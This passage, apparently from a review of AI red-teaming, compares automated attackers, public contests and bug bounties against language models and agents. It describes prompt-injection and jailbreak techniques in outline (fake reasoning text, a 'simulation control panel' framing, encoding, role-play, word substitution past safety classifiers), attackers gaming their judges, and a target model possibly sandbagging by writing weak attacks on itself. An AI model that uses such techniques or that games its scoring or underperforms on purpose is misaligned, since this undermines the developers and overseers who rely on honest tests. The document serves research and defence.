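The contestants had written those attacks for earlier models, changing the wording until something worked. An attack tailored to one model can fail on another that is no safer overall, as OpenAI saw when it tried GPT-Red's attacks on different defenders. If the contestants had attacked GPT-5.6 directly, they would have seen their old attempts fail and changed them. Replaying old attacks is useful for checking whether known flaws have returned, but it is little help in finding new ones.

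Published defences have often looked strong for this reason. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each. Against most, the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, although the developers had typically reported attack success rates near zero. Training on a fixed collection of attacks has a similar weakness, because a model can learn to recognise those attacks without resisting others that use the same idea. GPT-5.6's results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that generating new attacks throughout training helps, but the model may still overfit to the attacker that generates them.

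### Attackers that game the score

A trained attacker learns whatever raises its score. A mistake by the judge can raise the score as much as a real failure by the target, so the attacker may learn to trigger the judge's mistakes.

OpenAI's attackers often did this. In one test, the target's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program treated the Chinese characters as banned symbols and recorded a failure, although the ban was probably not meant to cover Chinese.

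Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiment had a subtler version of the problem. They averaged two scores, one for whether the target had produced the particular unsafe answer in the attacker's goal, and one from a general detector of unsafe text. The detector was easier to satisfy, so the attackers concentrated on it. Attackers trained over several attempts succeeded about 80% of the time by the detector's standard, but only 3% of the time at their assigned goals. Because they so rarely met those goals, a long list of them made the test seem to cover more than it did.

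*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how many apparently successful attacks were real successes. The researchers ran several common attacks on four open-weight models and used an automated judge to flag harmful responses. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. When the researchers tested four other judge models on an even mix of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. These were specialised safety judges from the research literature, and the best current models may do better.

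Attacks that sampled many responses and kept the one the judge rated worst were especially prone to false successes. The study allowed up to 10,000 tries per request, so even a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would almost certainly record a success.

Developers can make the scoring harder to game. In GPT-Red's jailbreak training, OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, because the target's reply would have contained nothing new. Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand, which is practical for hundreds of attacks but not for millions. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) has a language model write a separate marking guide for each goal, which gives the judge clearer instructions. In some of its experiments, however, the model under attack was also the judge, and a model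 that doesn't recognise a request as harmful may not recognise its own answer as harmful either.

### Goals that people set in advance

In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which automates attacks on AI agents, each scenario specifies the agent's task, the harmful goal, the judge and the material the attacker may change, so the attacker chooses only the attack.

GPT-Red has similar limits. OpenAI acknowledges people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. It also says GPT-Red has had less training on attacks using images, attacks that unfold over a long conversation, and jailbreaks. The results for GPT-5.6 therefore mostly concern prompt injection and give little indication of whether the model offers dangerous advice.

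A coverage score can hide this limitation. Wei and colleagues report that their search covered all six of its threat categories, but they chose those categories beforehand and counted each as covered once a single prompt in it scored above a threshold. Missing a kind of failure outside the six would not lower the score.

A language model can also help write the goals. Beutel and colleagues gave one a couple of examples and asked for 200 more, and also turned existing human attacks into goals. This produces far more goals than staff would write, but the examples still determine what kind of failure the model suggests. That is acceptable in many security tests, because a company already knows that it doesn't want its agent to leak passwords, and the hard part is finding out how an attacker could make it.

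### Can a model find its own failures?

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the attack loop the target could run on itself. After each failed attack, a critic explained why it had failed, and a proposer used the explanation to write the next attack. The researchers assigned these jobs either to the target, in the same session that had just resisted the attack, or to a separate session. Every role in a given test used the same underlying model, so differences in ability could not explain the results.

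The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 as agents in simulated workplaces, including a telecoms company and a customer database. The attacks were either harmful requests from the user or indirect prompt injections. A program checked whether the attack had achieved its goal, such as moving money or leaking data, so an alarming but harmless reply didn't count. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

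| Critic | Proposer | All tasks | Harmful requests | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target gave more useful explanations than a separate critic did, probably because it still had the full record of what it had read and done. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from that record before asking for an explanation, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. For instance, the success rate for harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 42% to 25%.

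But the target was much worse at writing the next attack. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when it had to write one. Refusals don't explain the whole decline, because GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time in one of its two set-ups and its success rate still fell sharply. It may have deliberately written weak attacks, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Kang and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but do not establish a motive.

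In a smaller test on GPT-5.5, results were again better when the target explained and a separate session attacked. But they were only 2 to 11 percentage points worse when the target did both jobs, compared with 17 in the main tests. In three of the four comparisons, the target working alone also did better than a separate critic and proposer. The weakness at proposing attacks may therefore depend on the model and its safety training. The paper gives the exact number of tasks and attempts only in the accompanying code, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge.

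In every arrangement, the benchmark supplied the harmful goal and was used to judge whether the attack had achieved it. The study shows that a model can help diagnose why an attack on it failed, but does not test whether a model could identify a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

A model with safeguards might refuse to red-team, and developers can avoid this problem more easily than most outsiders can. Beutel and colleagues avoided it by starting from an attacker model without safety training. Outsiders who use commercial models usually have to work with the safeguards in place, so they may need to use open-weight models or write the attacks themselves.

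## What have public contests and bounties found in AI systems?

Public contests and bounties let many outsiders attack the same AI system, mostly by hand. The first large contests took place in 2023. HackAPrompt, held online, collected more than 600,000 attempts to make language models ignore their instructions. According to CSET, that year's DEF CON exercise, a partnership with the White House, asked visitors to write one-off prompts that would draw unwanted responses from several models.

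AI products have since changed from chatbots to agents, so contest entrants now usually have to make an agent do something harmful.

### How a contest works

Most of the published results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers and runs an online contest platform called the Arena. Gray Swan has held 19 contests there since September 2024, covering 147 models, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes.

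Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these contests in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The organisers wrote 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. In each scenario, an agent has an ordinary task, and the attacker can insert text in one place to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

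In nearly every scenario, an attack counts as successful only if the agent also hides what it did from the user. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a judge model checks its final message for signs of the attack. Requiring concealment lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, so its published attack success rate is 8.5%.

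The organisers hid the models' names behind random labels, so entrants could not pick targets by reputation. They removed duplicates only if the text, the model and the scenario were all identical. An entrant could change one word of a successful attack and score another success, so the totals are a poor measure of how many distinct flaws the entrants found.

Each participating developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receive everything. The public gets the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but not on any closed model. Gray Swan also uses techniques that the crowd discovers in the Arena to train Shade, its automated attacker, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

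### The 2025 agent challenge

The largest contest with detailed published results ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that entrants tried to make agents leak private data, produce prohibited content, break their instructions or take forbidden actions. They could attack directly or through indirect prompt injection. The table compares this contest with the later one on indirect prompt injection.

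| | 2025 agent challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

A few dollars per success is very cheap, but that figure excludes the cost of building the scenarios and running the models, and many of the successes were variations on the same trick. The 2025 prizes partly encouraged this repetition. Some rewarded the total number of successes, which favours reusing whatever works, as Perez and colleagues' question-writer did with the word "invisible". There were also prizes for the first person to break a model, which favour trying new kinds of attack.

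An AI judge made the initial decisions in 2025, and human experts from the government institutes heard appeals. Entrants broke every model on every type of target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. These rates are higher than the 3.4% in the table because they are measured per session instead of per attempt.

Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke a model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten broke most models in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest but came out at about the same time. OpenAI found that old human attacks failed on GPT-5.6, which is consistent with these results because GPT-5.6 came out later and had trained against GPT-Red.

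Some entrants in 2025 inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, more than a year before OpenAI announced GPT-Red and its "fake chain-of-thought" attack. OpenAI's version may differ in its details, and GPT-Red may have found it independently, but the earlier entries make the attack weaker evidence that an automated attacker can find what a crowd has not.

### Attacks that work on several models

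Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% of attacks from the 2025 challenge transferred between models, meaning that an attack on one model also worked on another. Models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses, and attacks that had worked on robust models transferred best. Some attacks also worked across scenarios with little change. One template, which needed only a new harmful request each time, succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of the scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

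Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that beat one model also work on others by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their contest and on two more. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that beat Qwen worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks that transfer widely exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions.

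A contest against a robust model may therefore be valuable even if few attacks succeed, because each successful attack is likely to affect other companies' products too. The developer of a robust model may learn almost nothing from thousands of successful attacks on a weak one.

### What the 2026 results measure

The indirect prompt injection contest lasted three weeks, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 of the 41 scenarios because the organisers left out an opening round. OpenAI later reused the contest's scenarios to test GPT-Red.

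Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus, but entrants broke Gemini in only about three times as many scenarios (all 37, compared with 13 for Opus). They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or about 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, entrants would have broken Opus in about 30 scenarios rather than 13. Opus's weaknesses were therefore probably concentrated in a few scenarios, though entrants may also have put more effort into some scenarios than others.

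For all the models, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. In fuzzing, by contrast, each new flaw takes more and more work, but Böhme and Falk counted distinct flaws, while Dziemian and colleagues counted successes. An entrant with one trick that works 3% of the time will succeed at a steady rate by reusing it in slightly different words. The steady rate shows that the models were as easy to break at the end as at the start, but not that entrants were still discovering new weaknesses. On three of the models, successes began to rise faster after several thousand attempts, perhaps because somebody had found an effective strategy and reused it.

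A small number of skilled people found many of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups each came entirely from one person. In the largest group, one person submitted 63 attacks telling the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the contest might have missed its most widely applicable attack.

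Gray Swan's tracker also lists totals for an unnamed contest, in which only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke a model. Doubling the number of ordinary entrants might therefore add little, but a larger crowd is more likely to include one of the rare people who find many failures. Organisers can't easily pick those people in advance. The top performer on the original Arena, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

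Dziemian and colleagues warn that their attackers knew more than real ones would. Entrants could read the whole conversation up to the point of the attack, including which tools the agent had used, and knew exactly which action to aim for. A criminal who plants text on a web page usually has to guess all of this. They therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection. That seems right for the average attempt, but an attacker with more time than the contest's three weeks could still break scenarios that the entrants did not. The organisers also switched off reasoning for most models, and a limited test on one model, Kimi K2, suggested that reasoning made it somewhat harder to hijack.

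### The bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic ran narrower bounties on its Constitutional Classifiers to test whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak. These safety classifiers check both the user's request and the model's reply, and Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

In the first bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none had succeeded. However, the guarded model was a prototype that Anthropic could not have used in its products, because it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

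Anthropic then built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several narrower jailbreaks. The successful methods included encoding the text, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time.

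Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours does not show that the prototype was safer. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find none about 44% of the time. The first bounty was good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it could not show that none existed.

Anthropic has continued to pay for universal jailbreaks, and has since run a programme for Claude Fable 5. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a bounty of up to $25,000 that ran for about a week in May 2025 and a later one of up to $35,000. Participants join the later one by invitation or application and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The essay does not report results for either bounty.

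### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI excluded model behaviour from its first bounty, which opened in April 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports the company's argument that safety problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". By late 2026 OpenAI had three bounties, two of which covered model behaviour.

| Bounty | What it covers | Highest reward | Results |
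|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Ordinary software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | 209 rewarded reports by March 2025 |
| Safety | Hijacked agents and other AI-specific abuse | $7,500 | Six rewarded reports by mid-2026 |
| Biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | None given in OpenAI's July announcement |

The November 2026 increase in rewards applied only to the security bounty. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the typical reward for flaws of at least medium severity more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The 209 rewarded reports cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* also concern this bounty, so they don't measure how many failures outsiders have found in the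 models.

Besides hijacked agents, the safety bounty covers responses that reveal OpenAI's confidential information about how its models reason, and ways of evading account bans. Quinn reports the $7,500 limit in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. OpenAI will consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition close to its original objection. A tendency to flatter users would be hard to report under that rule, even if it did a lot of harm.

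According to the Forum essay, this bounty had rewarded only six reports, and recent rewards averaged $250, the minimum. The essay's count starts in July 2025, although OpenAI announced the public programme in March 2026. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may be reluctant to pay. OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

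The gap between the bounty's six rewarded reports and the contest's 8,648 successes is much smaller than it looks, because the bounty pays once for each flaw, while the contest counted every variation. Bounty hunters also have to attack a finished product with all its safeguards, decide for themselves what harm to aim for, and find an attack that works at least half the time. The essay calls that threshold far too high, but it may not be the main obstacle. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same GPT models, at least half worked again.

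OpenAI's biology bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, which the safety bounty excludes. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for a method of getting help with biological weapons, but it means that if no jailbreaks are published for several months, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or jailbreaks were found and kept private.

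Google's bounty for AI products has a similar gap. According to the Forum essay, the program pays up to $20,000 for reports of agents that take harmful actions or leak private data, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

### Gray Swan's bounty on production agents

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. New attack scenarios were released each week until November 2. Reflection's report describes the contest as a bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and manages its tools in real products. This avoids one weakness of earlier contests, which tested models in simplified settings, although the attacks still take place in a sandbox where they can't harm anyone. Kahn's article and Reflection's report contain no results,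 since both describe the contest at its launch or while it was under way.

Gray Swan has published summary figures for a different contest, which ran from November 16 to 27 and covered 24 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The models and tasks differed from those in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, so the similar range of success rates doesn't show that agents have stopped improving.

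Comparisons over time are also difficult because a fall in successful attacks could mean either that the models are stronger or that the best attackers have left. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 skilled entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Gray Swan has had to work to keep them interested, and the new Arena includes training for beginners.

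### How instructions steer the search

Entrants look for what the organisers ask them to find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied widely. Some simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories.

To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five exercises for people, including the 2025 agent challenge. An AI model rewrote each set to target three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making the poison ricin. The same attacker model then used each of the 45 resulting sets to attack five open-weight models. The table shows the share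 of attacks that succeeded.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions succeeded less often for two kinds of harm, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. One likely reason is that models have stronger safeguards on some subjects. On GLM-5.2, for example, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those about ricin succeeded 5.3% of the time. Testing only ricin would therefore make the model look much safer than testing physical harm in general.

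Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they did not (14.4%), and less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). These two results are less reliable because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. After adjusting for other factors, Feffer and colleagues found that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model by about 1.31.

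No people took part in the experiment, so it gives only indirect evidence about crowds. An AI attacker may follow instructions more literally than a person, who might ignore them and try something odd. But contest entrants have a strong reason to follow the rules, since they win nothing for a failure that the judges aren't looking for. For example, an entrant in the indirect prompt injection contest who noticed an agent giving a user terrible medical advice would have won no prize for it.

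Contests therefore lose part of the benefit of using a crowd. Entrants can contribute new methods of attack, as the person with the simulated control panel did, but the organisers have already chosen the harms, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red. The 2024 DEF CON contest let entrants choose more of the harms by accepting any significant departure from the model card, but judges had to read every report. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish, or at least describe, their instructions alongside the results, because an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody told the testers to look for.

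## When people and machines attacked the same AI systems, which found more?

Four published studies compared people with automated methods on the same AI systems. People did far better in the 2024 study. In 2025, people did better in one study and automated methods did better in another. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had succeeded more than six times as often as people. Automated attackers improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but changes in the rules of the comparisons also account for part of the reversal.

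### Long conversations against single messages

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated jailbreaking methods on versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, each with one of four added defences. Both tried to get harmful answers to the same 240 requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

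The people worked in an ordinary chat window and had 30 minutes for each request. Up to three people tried each request, without seeing one another's work. An apparent success counted only if another person, and then GPT-4o, confirmed it. Li and colleagues pooled the automated results similarly, counting a request as broken if any of the six methods succeeded.

On the three open-source defences, people succeeded on 20 to 65 percentage points more of the requests than the six automated methods combined. The number of requests on which only people succeeded was therefore at least 47 for the defence with the smallest gap and at least 157 for the one with the largest. Their successful attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average. On the fourth defence, a closed system called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70% of the requests, although the paper that introduced it had reported no successful automated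 attacks.

Automated results also poorly predicted which defence would hold up against people. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than a related open-source defence, but people broke Cygnet more often than the other defence.

The people had a large advantage because they could hold a conversation, while each automated method could send only one message. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several messages, because its code was not yet available. They also ran the six automated methods at their default settings. Two of those methods had an advantage over the people because they could use the target's internal parameters.

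Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better at red-teaming. They add that people cost orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. At up to 90 minutes per request, testing a single defence could take 360 hours of work.

A second experiment used a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. People recovered answers to more of the 43 questions than the six automated methods combined, by 26 percentage points, but they found this much harder than ordinary jailbreaking. Their skill at jailbreaking did not fully make up for their lack of technical training in biosecurity. They struggled to succeed within half an hour, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total.

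### Scripts against typing on Crucible

Crucible is a free collection of AI security puzzles run by Dreadnode, a company that sells automated security testing for AI. In a typical puzzle, the user tries to make a chatbot reveal a secret it was told to protect. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them, and Crucible provides example code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles.

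Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, and those who typed everything solved it 47.6% of the time. The automated group contained 347 cases, each covering one user's work on one puzzle. Users relied entirely on automation in 160 of these cases, with a success rate of 76.9%, and mixed automated and manual sessions in the other 187, with a success rate of 63.1%.

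The study compares people who use programs with people who don't, all of them outside the companies that built the models. It therefore provides little evidence about a developer's own testing.

The main weakness is that users chose their own method. Someone able and willing to write an attack program is probably more skilled and more determined than someone briefly trying out the site. Many users were only trying it out, since the median user made 18 attempts and 41% never solved a puzzle.

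The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation makes this worse. They had no record of who had used a program, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. A visitor who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a failure of the manual approach, while persistence made a session more likely to count as automated. For less obvious sessions, they used a trained classifier and then two AI judges. The judges disagreed considerably, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o 881.

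Automated sessions made far more attempts than manual ones, though the exact figures are doubtful. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts for an automated session and 8 for a manual one. But 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions can have averaged only about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 8 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 8% of the time and 72 would do so about half the time, so the number of attempts alone could produce a large gap. Making many attempts is a benefit of automation, but it doesn't make each attempt any better than one a person would write.

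Counting the mixed cases as automated also credits automation when a user's script fails and the user then solves the puzzle by hand. This did not create automation's lead, because the purely automated cases succeeded even more often. The lower rate for mixed cases also does not show that human involvement hurts, since users may switch methods because they are stuck.

Few people write a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so automated attempts were more common on hard puzzles, which probably lowered their overall success rate. Automated attempts still had a higher success rate than manual ones on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so the choice of puzzles is unlikely to explain the result. Some of those comparisons rest on one or two automated solutions.

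When manual users succeeded, they were often faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. The paper elsewhere describes manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, which doesn't match those medians. The easy puzzles explain some of the difference in speed. In one of the paper's two examples, a user got a secret out of a chatbot on the twelfth try by turning the request into a riddle. In the other, a program got at a hidden database table after 613 failed attempts. A person would probably have given up on that approach much sooner.

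### A crowd against one automated search

In their October 2025 study of 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues compared contest participants with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The scenarios involved indirect prompt injection against agents that handled tasks such as email and travel bookings. The search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the attack, broke 20 of the scenarios (69%) within 800 queries each. The contest participants collectively broke all 29.

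The comparison pooled many people's attempts but used only a single run of the automated search. Usually fewer than 500 people tried a given scenario, and it counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. If 200 people each had an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. The crowd could therefore have earned its perfect score even if a typical entrant rarely succeeded.

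Repeating the search might have closed the gap. At best, if each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs would break about 97% of the scenarios on average, and four would have about a 76% chance of breaking all 29. At worst, the search would never break the nine scenarios it missed. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect several independent runs to help significantly. More queries within one run might help much less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

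People also appeared to need fewer queries than the search, but this measure has the same problem. A scenario counted as broken within 50 queries if any person broke it within 50, regardless of how many queries everyone else used.

Comparing the search with individual people avoids pooling their results. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. With so few people and scenarios, this is close to a tie. The people also divided their effort unevenly between scenarios, and choosing the best of three after seeing the results favours the humans.

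The contest held people back in other ways. Entrants weren't told which defences were in use, whereas the search received a detector's confidence score whenever the defence was a detector. An entrant's attack scored only if it also let the agent finish the user's original task. Nasr and colleagues dropped that condition when they compared people with the search, but the entrants had worked under it. The scoring also favoured short attacks, so some entrants spent time trimming attacks that already worked.

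### What the 84% and 13% measure

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the system succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. OpenAI's technical paper describes the same comparison using average attack success rates. The two measures can differ widely for a crowd of hundreds.

The results of the original contest help narrow down what the 13% could mean. Dziemian and colleagues saved up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, and they saved 109 for GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13. The contest's two main rounds had 37 scenarios, so the crowd broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios where people could attack it. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second round. If that round had half of the scenarios, the minimum would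 be about 70%.

The 13% is therefore unlikely to be the crowd's combined result. It is also unlikely to be the success rate per attempt in the contest, which was at most 8.5% for any model.

The figure is most likely the average success rate of saved human attacks when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1. According to its paper, OpenAI took a dataset of human-written attacks, removed each attack and had its own models write a replacement. Only 109 of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues saved came from successes against GPT-5.1, and attacks that beat a weak model often fail on a stronger one. If this reading is right, OpenAI compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with human attacks mostly written for other models.

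This explanation fits a result for GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It roughly matched the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target. Contest entrants could watch the target respond and try again, so it would be surprising for a model without that feedback to match their best efforts. The result is much less surprising if most of the human attacks had also never been tested on GPT-5.1.

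GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still, even when both made the same number of test queries, and it tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5. GPT-Red's success rate kept rising with more computing power per attack.

GPT-Red may also have been well adapted to its target. The scenarios were new to it, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. During that training, it often had access to the probabilities the target model assigned to words, which contest entrants did not have.

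An 84% success rate in unfamiliar scenarios is impressive whatever the human figure means, and GPT-Red very probably outperforms a typical contest entrant. Whether it outperforms the whole crowd is much less certain, since the crowd's combined share could be anywhere from 35% upwards. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### The four comparisons side by side

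| | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Llama 3 8B with added defences | Chatbots and other systems in 30 puzzles | Several models as agents, with and without defences | GPT-5.1 as an agent |
| Attempts by people | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | As many as each user chose | As many as each entrant chose | Attacks from an earlier contest |
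| Attempts by machine | Six methods at default settings | As many as each user chose | One run of up to 800 queries | Drafts tested on the target, then a final attack |
| Feedback to people | The target's replies | The target's replies | The agent's reasoning and actions | The replies of the models they attacked |
| Feedback to machine | Varied, with internal parameters for two methods | The target's replies | The agent's output and a critic's score | The target's behaviour and judges' feedback |
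| Pooling | Any person against any method | None, each user counted separately | Any person against one run | Probably an average over human attacks |
| Winner | People | Automation | People together, with the best individual near a tie | GPT-Red |
| Who ran it | Scale AI, which sells red-teaming by people | Dreadnode, which sells automated testing | Researchers at AI companies, universities and a contest organiser | OpenAI, which built GPT-Red |

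In three of the four studies, the organisation running the study sold or had built the winner. This doesn't make the results false, and Li and colleagues and OpenAI both published cautions about their own findings. But other reasonable choices of time limits, amount of feedback and pooling rule could have favoured the other side.

None of the studies gave people and machines equal budgets. Nasr and colleagues' contest offered $20,000 in prizes, which doesn't account for the time of people who won nothing. The cost of training GPT-Red would be hard to justify for a single test, but OpenAI can spread it over thousands of scenarios and several generations of models. Organizers who rely on people have to recruit them again each time.

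### Better attackers and different rules

The clearest evidence that automated attackers improved comes from circuit breakers, a defence tested in both of the studies where people outperformed machines. It interferes with a model's internal activity when the model starts to produce something harmful. When Li and colleagues tested it on HarmBench in 2024, people broke it more often than all six automated methods combined. A year later, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model against it, also on HarmBench, and the attacker succeeded every time.

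That attacker benefited from looser rules as well as better methods. It could try repeatedly, learn from its scores and use the probabilities that the target assigned to harmful text, which people in a chat window could not see. The result shows that automated attacks can now break a defence that earlier ones struggled with, but it does not show that they can do so with an ordinary user's access.

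OpenAI's comparisons between automated attackers keep more of the rules constant. Besides the contest scenarios, OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks, with the same tools and three independent runs each. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the rest while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red's training therefore helped most where attacks were hardest to find, which matters more to a developer than breaking easy targets faster.

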